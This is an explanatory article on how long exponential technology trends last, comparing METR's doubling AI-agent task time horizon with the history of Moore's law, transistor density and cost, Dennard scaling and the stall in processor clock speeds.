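# How long exponential technology trends last: Moore's law, other doubling trends, and the AI agent time horizon

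## What is a doubling-time trend, and which one is in question for AI agents?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The time it takes to double is then constant, and this doubling time is the usual way to state how fast a technology improves. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Since 1975, engineers have put that interval at about two years. Disk storage, DNA sequencing and solar power have followed similar trends, several of which changed pace.

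In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. At that pace, agents would within a few years complete software projects that take a skilled person a month. The trend is young, so much of the evidence on whether it will continue has to come from older trends: how long they lasted, what ended them, and whether anyone could have predicted when they would end.

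### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A doubling time of seven months therefore gives a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a doubling time of two years gives about 1.41, or 41% growth. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12/log₂(g) months, so one that grows 40% a year doubles roughly every 25 months.

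The number of doublings between two values is

n = log₂(end value / start value)

which on a pocket calculator is ln(end/start) divided by ln 2. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven, and this is why gaps that look enormous can close quickly while a trend lasts.

Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart because each doubling adds as much as the quantity had reached before it, which makes the early years look flat. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as high as the step from 100 to 200. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line with slope 1/T, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR's chart uses this scale, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a straight line on it already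 means exponential progress.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Progress in chips can be measured by counting components, but AI agents had no obvious unit. Scores on individual tests were a poor substitute because models went from failing a test to nearly perfect marks within a few years, and percentages on different tests were not comparable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as the common unit. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the agent is predicted to succeed in half of its attempts.

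The researchers assembled 170 tasks from three collections: 66 single-step actions that take between one and 30 seconds, 97 software and reasoning tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow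 attempt from dominating). The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

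Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks. Such a curve then gives it about a 36% chance on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour one. An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore complete some longer tasks and fail some shorter ones. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks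 of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People often misread the chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though it is easy to mistake it for the time an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours. The task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one.

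The time horizon also depends on who is timed. The people METR timed came to each task fresh, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave such contractors a few real issues from their own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore falls some way short of what an experienced employee does in a working day.

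### The seven-month finding

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and added after the paper was first published. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts it at about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update.

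The 50% success threshold looks arbitrary, and it does affect the length of the horizons, which were four to six times shorter at 80% success. But the doubling time at 80% was 204 days, practically the same as at 50%.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their line more than its height. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers every model's horizon by a common factor, which shifts the dates at which models reach a given horizon but does not change the doubling time. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would be 3.3 doublings behind the measured one, or 23 months at the seven-month doubling time.

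This reassurance holds only if the error is the same factor throughout. It probably was not when the researchers repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from public software projects. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspect the human times are the cause. Annotators had estimated those times for engineers already familiar with the code, and the estimates fell furthest below the contractors' times on the easiest tasks. This makes weak models look weaker than they were and the trend line too steep. A gap between performance on tests and at work raises the same issue. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique published on Ramez Naam's website in November 2026, estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes with 80% success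 inside OpenAI. A constant gap of that size would delay the trend by five doublings, about three years at the original pace. The essay argues that the gap is widening, in which case the doubling time on real work is also longer.

### From an hour to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, and Kwa and colleagues took it as their landmark because new employees start to be useful at around that point. Going from a one-hour to a 167-hour horizon takes log₂(167), or about 7.4 doublings. How long this lasts depends entirely on the doubling time:

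| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from one hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 27 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 15 years |

The two-year row matches the pace of Moore's law. If the agent trend slowed to this pace, it would still be exponential and a straight line on METR's chart, but agents would reach a time horizon of one working month near the end of a long-term plan rather than in the near future.

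Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They calculated the interval by varying the tasks, the models and the fitting method. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say are the sources of most of the uncertainty.

### Breaks and S-curves

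A break is a lasting change in the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends upward if growth has quickened and downward if it has slowed. A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time can fail in either direction, although the common worry about exponentials is that they must end. Kwa and colleagues say that training models specifically to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research itself, could speed the trend up, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. They found a hint of a speed-up in o3, which lay significantly above the long-run line. But one model above the line is not yet a break, and it takes several more points to distinguish a new slope from chance.

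People most often picture a downward break as an S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. (The curve that relates success to task length has the same mathematical shape, but this one describes growth over time.) Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100. In its first three doubling times, an unlimited exponential would reach 2, 4 and 8, while the S-curve would reach 1.98, 3.9 and 7.5, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After seven doubling times, the exponential is at 128 and the S-curve is at 56. By then the S-curve has passed its inflection point, at half the ceiling, after which each absolute gain is smaller than the one before.

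The time horizon has no maximum by definition, unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues write that an AI as generally capable as people could technically have an infinite time horizon. If growth in the horizon levels off, the cause will have to be a limit on something that drives it, such as computing power or money, or a test that has run out of hard tasks. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown.

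### The age of a trend

Comparing trends as different as those in chips and AI agents requires the same five facts about each: the quantity, the years of steady growth, the doubling time, the number of doublings, and what changed afterward. For AI agents, the quantity is the 50% time horizon on software tasks, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It grew from two seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. Since then, the doublings seem to have come faster.

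The list includes both years and doublings because a trend's age can be measured in either, and the two measures can give opposite impressions. The original agent trend was young at six years, but it had already gone through nearly 12 doublings, as many as a trend with a two-year doubling time completes in 23 years. Which measure matters depends on why trends end. If the obstacle is a physical limit or a budget, there is room for a certain number of doublings, and a fast trend uses them up sooner. If trends end because an industry loses interest or customers stop paying for more, calendar years may be the better guide.

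Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether a trend's lifespan is counted in doublings or in years. Suppose an older technology doubled every two years for 30 years, which is 15 doublings. If the agent trend also lasted 15 doublings from 2019, at its original pace it would end in late 2027 at a horizon of about 18 hours, less than the work week that Faisal reports for recent models. If it instead lasted 30 years, it would double 51 times, taking the horizon from two seconds to more than 140 million years. The first forecast already looks too low and the second is absurd as a task length, so we cannot apply an older trend's lifespan to agents in either unit without knowing what ended that trend.

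## How long has Moore's law held?

Moore's law is more than 60 years old, and how long it has held depends on the measure. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) in a leading chip has doubled about every two years since 1971 and was still on that pace in 2026, though chipmakers now keep it up partly by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Progress on three other measures has slowed or come into dispute since about 2012: the number of transistors that fit on a given area, the cost of each transistor, and the time between manufacturing generations.

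### The 1965 forecast

In 1965, an integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one silicon chip, usually cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. The main customer was the military. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wanted to show that chips would become the cheaper option. He based his argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) on the cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of its silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. The cost per component was therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

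The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore extended the line to 1975, when it would reach 65,000. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the earliest was a single transistor from 1959 and the latest was a laboratory device with about 60 components, which Fairchild had not yet put on sale. Going from one component to 60 takes about six doublings, and Moore used these to forecast ten more. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said he'd had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was, and that precision hardly mattered to his argument that electronics would become cheap.

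The forecast came close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, which would give the 1975 chip half the predicted number of components. But progress was less smooth than the famous chart suggests. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, points out that Moore's 1975 version of the chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any product of those years came near the complexity manufacturers could have achieved, so these chips would have fallen below the line. Yearly doubling therefore described what the industry could make economically, and for several years the chips on sale lagged behind it.

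### Two years and 18 months

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the sources of growth since 1959, an increase of about 65,000 times, or 16 doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which multiply to about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he mostly meant that designers had filled space they used to waste on isolating and connecting components.

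Larger chips contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and clever design 6.6. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but designers had little wasted space left to remove. Intel was developing a type of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), whose active parts were already almost as close together as possible. Moore estimated that better design could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components about every 21 months. For simplicity, Moore rounded the share of clever design up to half, which gave his forecast of a doubling every two years.

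Moore correctly predicted the new doubling time, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. He thought yearly doubling would last until about 1980 because Intel had even denser CCD memories on the way. Then Intel found that stray radiation from the packaging could erase bits stored in a CCD. It dropped the product line, and the pace slowed to a doubling every two years almost at once. As Mollick notes, Moore had inside knowledge of what was coming, but in this case it misled him about the timing. Another of his 1975 extrapolations was much less accurate. He expected silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to keep growing as they had since 1959. A colleague later calculated that this implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000, but the largest in use in 2006 were about 12 inches.

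Many people know the law as a doubling every 18 months, but Moore denied giving that figure. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, it came from David House, an Intel executive, and Moore never formally accepted it. House's figure is usually taken to mean computing performance, which rose faster than the transistor count because the transistors also became faster. *Measuring Moore's Law*, by the economist Kenneth Flamm (2018), instead traces the 18 months to DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. From the mid-1970s, a new generation of DRAM chips with four times the capacity came out every three years, which is one doubling every 18 months.

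That figure was accurate for the capacity of a memory chip, but part of the gain came from larger chips. Mollick measured the transistors per square millimeter on 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that this density doubled about every 26 months. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months produces about hundredfold growth, compared with 32-fold for doubling every 24 months.

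### From 2,300 transistors to 336 billion

Long-run estimates usually start with the Intel 4004 of 1971, a processor with about 2,300 transistors. From then until 2010, the largest microprocessors doubled their transistor count about every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law*. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI, now have the most transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell of 2024 has 208 billion, according to Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), and its successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Blackwell's count is 26.4 doublings above the 4004's after 53 years, and Rubin's is 27.1 doublings above it after 55, so both give a doubling time of 24 months.

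But Blackwell and Rubin each consist of two dies, which Nvidia connects inside a package, as the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes. A die is one continuous piece of silicon, and the 4004 was a single die. Each Rubin die covers about 800 square millimeters, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), and this is about the largest size anyone can manufacture. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon, can expose only a limited area at a time, so designers have to add dies to get more silicon than this.

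The effect of these changes depends on the period:

| Comparison | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 to Rubin package, 1971–2026 | 146 million times | 27.1 | 24 months |
| Intel 4004 to one Rubin die, 1971–2026 | 73 million times | 26.1 | 25 months |
| Intel 4004 to Rubin, per square millimeter, 1971–2026 | 1.1 million times | 20.1 | 33 months |
| Nvidia H100 to Rubin package, 2022–2026 | 4.2 times | 2.1 | 23 months |
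| Nvidia H100 to one Rubin die, 2022–2026 | 2.1 times | 1.1 | 45 months |

The extra die hardly matters over 55 years, because it adds only one doubling to 26, but it has supplied about half the growth since 2022. Nvidia's H100 was a single die, already near the size limit, with 80 billion transistors. If Nvidia had stayed with one die, its transistor count would have taken nearly four years to double instead of two.

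The third row removes the effect of chip size. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimeters and the two Rubin dies together measure about 1,600, so seven of the 27 doublings came from using more silicon. Those doublings are worth less than the ones from shrinking transistors, which fits more of them into the same area. Adding a second die also doubles the count, but someone has to pay for twice as much silicon.

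The trend in transistors per chip also depends on what counts as a chip, and it can continue for a long time if that definition keeps expanding. Nvidia advertised a "superchip" with six trillion transistors that contains four Rubin dies and a central processor. PC Gamer calculated that reaching that total would take 30 dies, even at a generous 200 billion transistors each, so Nvidia must have counted other parts, presumably memory. SiliconANGLE gives a figure of 220 trillion for a whole rack of this equipment.

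### What slowed, and when

Chipmakers introduce new manufacturing methods in generations, or nodes, which they name after a length such as 28, 14 or 10 nanometers. Ideally, each generation cuts the smallest dimension by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half, a transistor takes up about half the area, and about twice as many fit in the same space. The names no longer match any particular dimension, so one company's 10-nanometer node may not be equivalent to another's.

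Density, cost and the interval between generations each have their own history. The figures for density and cost here are Intel's, because it published a consistent series:

| Quantity | Steady period | Doubling time | Number of doublings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1959–1975 | 12 months | 15–16 | Designers ran out of wasted space, and the doubling time rose to two years |
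| Transistors per chip or package | 1971–2026 | 24 months | 27 | No lasting break, but recent growth relies on extra dies |
| Transistors per unit area | 2002–2014 | 32 months | 4.5 | Gains per generation became much smaller |
| Cost per transistor | 2002–2014 | Halved every 45 months | 3.2 halvings | Chip buyers reported that costs had stopped falling |
| Manufacturing generations | Mid-1990s to 2014 | One every 2 years | About 9 generations | The interval lengthened to between three and four years |

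The interval between generations was about three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, according to Flamm, and fell to two once the industry coordinated its plans. In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that "our cadence today is closer to 2½ years than two", Fortune (2015) reported. Intel had already launched its 14-nanometer Broadwell chips late, eWeek noted. It then postponed volume production at 10 nanometers from late 2016 to the second half of 2017, according to AnandTech. It missed that date too, and by 2018 it was promising 10-nanometer products no earlier than the end of that year. Flamm concludes that the two-year cycle definitively ended in 2014.

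Some of this was specific to Intel. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* discussed at the time whether Moore's law was faltering or a competitor was catching up. By early 2017, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, was reportedly producing 10-nanometer chips for Apple. But engineers widely regarded that process as only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14 nanometers. TSMC's later schedule also suggests that the industry has slowed. It planned volume production of its N2 generation for late 2025 and of the next full redesign, A14, for 2028. An intermediate process, A16, has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

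Density is a better measure of progress than the time between generations, because a company can make up for a longer gap by shrinking its transistors more. Intel's figures show that the area per transistor fell by 38% with each generation from 130 to 22 nanometers, less than the ideal 50%, largely because the wiring between transistors grew more complex. Flamm finds it puzzling that the reduction was the same in five successive generations, and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend rather than measured averages. At 14 nanometers, the area fell by about half. Over all these generations, density doubled about every 32 months, close to the 33-month doubling time between the 4004 and Rubin. So even in its good years, Intel needed larger chips to double the transistor count every two years.

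The newest generations increase density much less. TSMC announced in April 2025 that A14 would increase logic density by more than 20% over N2. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, TSMC senior vice president Kevin Zhang put A14's density at 1.23 times N2's for logic circuits and at least 1.2 times for mixed designs. At 20% to 23% every three years, density would take 10 to 11 years to double.

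The smaller steps between full generations do not change this conclusion. N2U, a revision of N2 that TSMC plans to produce in 2028, is only 2% to 3% denser than the version it improves on (TSMC, 2026). A13, due in 2029, reduces die area by 6% compared with A14, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. A13 keeps customers' existing design rules, so they get this small gain without redesigning their chips. These figures are TSMC's targets and the finished chips may differ, but the company has little reason to understate its own technology.

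### The dispute over cost

Flamm splits the cost of a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of silicon × area per transistor

For decades, the processing cost per unit area rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically switched to larger wafers. Halving the area of a transistor therefore almost halved its cost. A new generation every three years would cut the cost by 21% a year, and one every two years would cut it by almost 30%. The last switch to larger wafers came around 2002. The industry expected another at 22 nanometers, but it never happened.

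Intel told its shareholders in 2015 that the cost per transistor was still falling. Between 2002 and 2014, the cost of processing a unit area rose to about 2.5 times its 2002 level, but the area per transistor fell to about 4% of its 2002 level, so the cost per transistor dropped by 89%. By Intel's account, it fell fastest from 2012 to 2014, by 22% a year.

Companies that design chips and pay others to manufacture them reported the opposite. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Charts that circulated between 2012 and 2016 showed the cost per transistor rising after 28 nanometers, and Samsung's director of marketing for contract manufacturing acknowledged that it had risen at 14 nanometers. Nvidia and AMD therefore skipped the 20-nanometer generation and waited five years after their first 28-nanometer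 graphics processors before moving to a new process.

Flamm suggests that the two sides were partly measuring different things. The charts probably included the costs of designing a chip and making the masks that carry its pattern, which are not part of a manufacturer's processing costs. He cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A design cost of $270 million adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 100 million of them, but $270 if it makes one million. A new generation could therefore lower the cost per chip for a company with Intel's sales and raise it for a smaller customer.

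Design costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because price declines also slowed for memory chips, whose design costs are spread over enormous quantities. The Bank of Japan's price index for memory fell by about 29% a year from 2005 to 2011, but only 14% a year from 2011 to 2016. But prices are an imperfect guide to costs. Three companies controlled at least 80% of DRAM sales by 2011, and weaker competition may have kept prices up. There is good evidence that costs fell more slowly after about 2012, but not that the cost per transistor rose for everyone.

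### Is Moore's law dead?

Those who say the law is alive usually mean that manufacturers can still fit more transistors on a chip. On the call where he announced Intel's slower cadence, Krzanich said the company's strategy had "disproved the death of Moore's Law predictions many times over" (The Next Platform, *Intel Slows Moore's Law Pace As Enterprise Spending Tightens*). Fortune (2024) makes a similar case. Some experts had expected physics to stop progress in 2010, when the most advanced chips were at 28 nanometers, and others in 2020, at 5 nanometers, but chipmakers went past both. In 2018, Flamm reported that even some Intel technologists expected the regular shrinking of conventional silicon to end within five years, but TSMC still plans denser chips for 2029.

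Asked in 2006 when the law would end, Moore said "Not very soon", but added that he could see only a decade or so ahead. He had always been able to see how to make the next two or three generations, and by then Intel's researchers could see four. The failed predictions are good evidence against a sudden stop but provide little evidence about a slowdown, since a density that doubles every ten years is still growing.

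People who say the law is dead, or at least broken, are talking about the schedule or the cost. Flamm bases his conclusion on the time between generations and on prices, while the chip designers cared about what they paid per transistor. Nvidia was among the companies that complained about costs, but the processors it now sells can be used to argue that the transistor count is still on track.

The two sides can disagree because the law's meaning has changed over time. Mollick argues that it was a succession of different laws, each adapted to the industry of its day, which made it look more accurate than it was. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as the number of transistors doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". A package with twice as much silicon has twice as many transistors, but its cost may rise by more than that definition allows. Moore's original version was stricter still,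 because it tracked the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. By that standard, a denser chip continues the trend only if its transistors are also cheaper. For a company that ordered chips in small numbers, the law may have ended at 28 nanometers, around 2012, while by Intel's figures it still held in 2014.

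## Why did processor speed stop doubling while transistor counts went on?

For about three decades, making transistors smaller also made processors faster. Around 2004, clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes each second) leveled off at a little under four billion, while the number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years. Speed stopped rising because engineers could still shrink transistors but could no longer lower the voltage in proportion. At a fixed voltage, a chip full of smaller, faster transistors would have become too hot to cool.

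### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because every switch moves a small electric charge. Hennessy (2020), a computer architect who shared the 2017 Turing Award, gives the standard relation:

power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge a circuit holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Because the voltage is squared, halving it cuts the power to a quarter.

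The rule that chipmakers followed for the next 30 years comes from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. These IBM engineers worked out what happens to a circuit if every length in it, including the thickness of its layers, shrinks by a factor k and the voltage falls by the same factor:

- Capacitance falls to 1/k. It is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer, and the area shrinks by k² while the thickness shrinks by k.
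- Current also falls to 1/k.
- Switching time falls to 1/k. It equals the charge, C × V, divided by the current, or (1/k × 1/k) ÷ 1/k. The frequency can therefore rise by a factor of k.
- Power per transistor falls to 1/k², which is the product of 1/k for capacitance, 1/k² for the squared voltage and k for frequency.

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. This offsets the drop in each transistor's power, and the power per unit area stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling. The lower voltage also keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant, since the field is voltage divided by distance. Electrons then move as fast as before but travel a shorter distance.

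Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometers thick, a fivefold reduction (k = 5). When they plotted current against voltage and stretched the small transistor's scales fivefold, the two sets of curves nearly coincided. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they could not measure the transistors' lengths precisely.

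In a typical chip generation, k is about 1.4. A chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. Designers could also use the extra transistors to do more work in each cycle. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts this gain at another factor of 1.4, so performance doubled with each generation.

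### The voltage problem

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But some current leaks through even below the threshold. This leakage falls exponentially as the control electrode's voltage drops, at a rate that depends on the temperature, not on the transistor's size.

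Suppose the current falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. A transistor with a threshold of 0.5 volts then leaks 1/100,000 of its threshold current when it is off. If engineers halve the threshold to 0.25 volts, it leaks about 1/300, which is more than 300 times as much. This leakage is tolerable in a chip with a few thousand transistors, but a chip with hundreds of millions wastes a great deal of power even when idle.

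In 1974, Dennard and colleagues identified leakage below the threshold as one exception to their scaling rule. Lowering the absolute temperature in proportion to the transistor's size would in theory have fixed it, but for their fivefold shrink this meant running the chip at about −213°C. It would also have upset the scaling of the current. They concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leakage, which at the time mainly concerned certain memory chips. They had therefore published the physical cause of the break 30 years before it happened, though nobody could have worked out the date from their paper.

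By 2004, some layers in a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, and current leaked even from transistors that were switched off, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems and technology group, said that "classical scaling is dead".

The power formula shows what this did to clock speed. In the table, lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4 in one generation, the number of transistors doubles, and the chip's total switching power stays the same:

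| Voltage | Energy per switch | Possible clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 29%, as in Dennard scaling | 0.35 times | 1.4 times |
| Falls 16% | 0.5 times | Unchanged |
| Unchanged | 0.71 times | 0.71 times |

Gustavus Adolphus College's figures match the first row for older generations and the middle row for more recent ones, when the number of switches per unit of energy only doubled. If designers had kept the voltage fixed and still made the clock 1.4 times faster each generation, power per unit area would have doubled each time.

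Mark Bohr of Intel, quoted by the chip technology company Rambus, agreed that Dennard's simple rules were "no longer a sufficient strategy". He was still optimistic because the industry was developing new materials and transistor shapes. These helped chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip but did not bring back the old growth in clock speed.

### From 740 kilohertz to a canceled Pentium

The Intel 4004 of 1971 ran at 740,000 cycles a second and used about half a watt (González, *Trends in Processor Architecture*, 2018). In October 2004, Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.6 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.6 billion cycles a second (Silicon Semiconductor, *Intel stops the clock race*, 2004). Clock speed had doubled about 12 times in 33 years, or once every 32 months on average. It doubled faster, about every 26 months, between the IBM PC of 1981, which ran at about 5 megahertz, and the 2 GHz chips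 of 2000.

Just before the plateau, in February 2002, Markoff (2002) reported in the New York Times article *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that chip speeds were doubling more often than every 18 months. Engineers were achieving this by shrinking the part of the transistor under the gate (its control electrode) faster than before.

Two years later, in May 2004, Intel dropped two processors it had planned for 2005: Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. Its spokesperson said the company was "reprioritizing our resources" to bring forward dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). Another spokesman told eWeek that progress on dual-core designs had made the two chips unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead pointed to power consumption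 and the difficulty of making high-frequency processors with Intel's new 90-nanometer process. The fate of Intel's 4 GHz Pentium supports this explanation. Intel had promised it by the end of 2004, but postponed it in August and abandoned it in October.

Dennard scaling keeps power per unit area constant, but the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) notes that the total power of a chip had been growing exponentially for years. Larger chips account for some of this growth. The rest suggests that designers were already raising clock speeds beyond what smaller transistors alone would allow, and relying on better cooling to remove the extra heat. By the mid-2000s, more power was hard to justify economically, so designers could no longer raise speeds this way either.

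Clock speeds have barely risen since 2004. The newest processors in a chart from *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), which ends in 2022, can reach 5.1 GHz in short bursts, half a doubling above the 2004 level after 18 years. Their normal clock speeds are 2.8 and 3.2 GHz, below that of Intel's fastest chip in 2004.

### How much did a single processor slow down?

Clock speed is only part of a processor's performance, which also depends on how many instructions it completes in each cycle. The textbook's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, tracks both together through SPEC, a set of standard programs that engineers use to time computers. The growth rates are the chapter's, and the doubling times follow from them:

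| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | 2.6 |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 10.3 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 2.4 |
| 2011–2015 | Just under 12% | About 6 years | 0.7 |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8 years | 0.9 |

If the 52% growth had continued from 2003 to 2022, processors would have ended up about 190 times as fast as they did.

By the chapter's estimate, better transistors and circuits alone would have made processors about 35% faster each year before 2003. The rest of the speedup came from better designs, which made processors 7.5 times as fast by 2003 as they would otherwise have been. Designers added caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and found ways for processors to work on several instructions at once.

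This overlap between instructions also had a limit. Programs constantly branch depending on results that the processor has not calculated yet, so it has to guess which instructions come next. A processor with 60 instructions in progress may have 15 such guesses among them. To have a 90% chance that all 15 are right, it must get each one right 99.3% of the time. A wrong guess wastes time and energy, and the wasted energy mattered more once heat had become the limit. Gains from overlapping instructions therefore weakened at about the same time as gains from clock speed.

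The most recent growth rate is uncertain. The textbook's previous edition put growth since 2015 at only 3.5% a year, as lecture slides from Florida State University show, which means a doubling time of 20 years, compared with eight in the new edition. The older figure made the slowdown look much worse, but it covered only a few years and was calculated before there were enough results from the newest version of SPEC.

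These figures may also not describe a single processor. Since 2007, the fastest SPEC results have come from software that automatically spreads a program over several processors. *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (Rupp) attributes most of the later gains to software that finds work a chip can do in parallel. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) cites much lower estimates. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year but said it had turned out closer to 5%, and a chart from AMD's Chuck Moore suggested that performance had recently started to fall. The 23% for 2003 to 2011 is therefore probably too high for one processor working alone.

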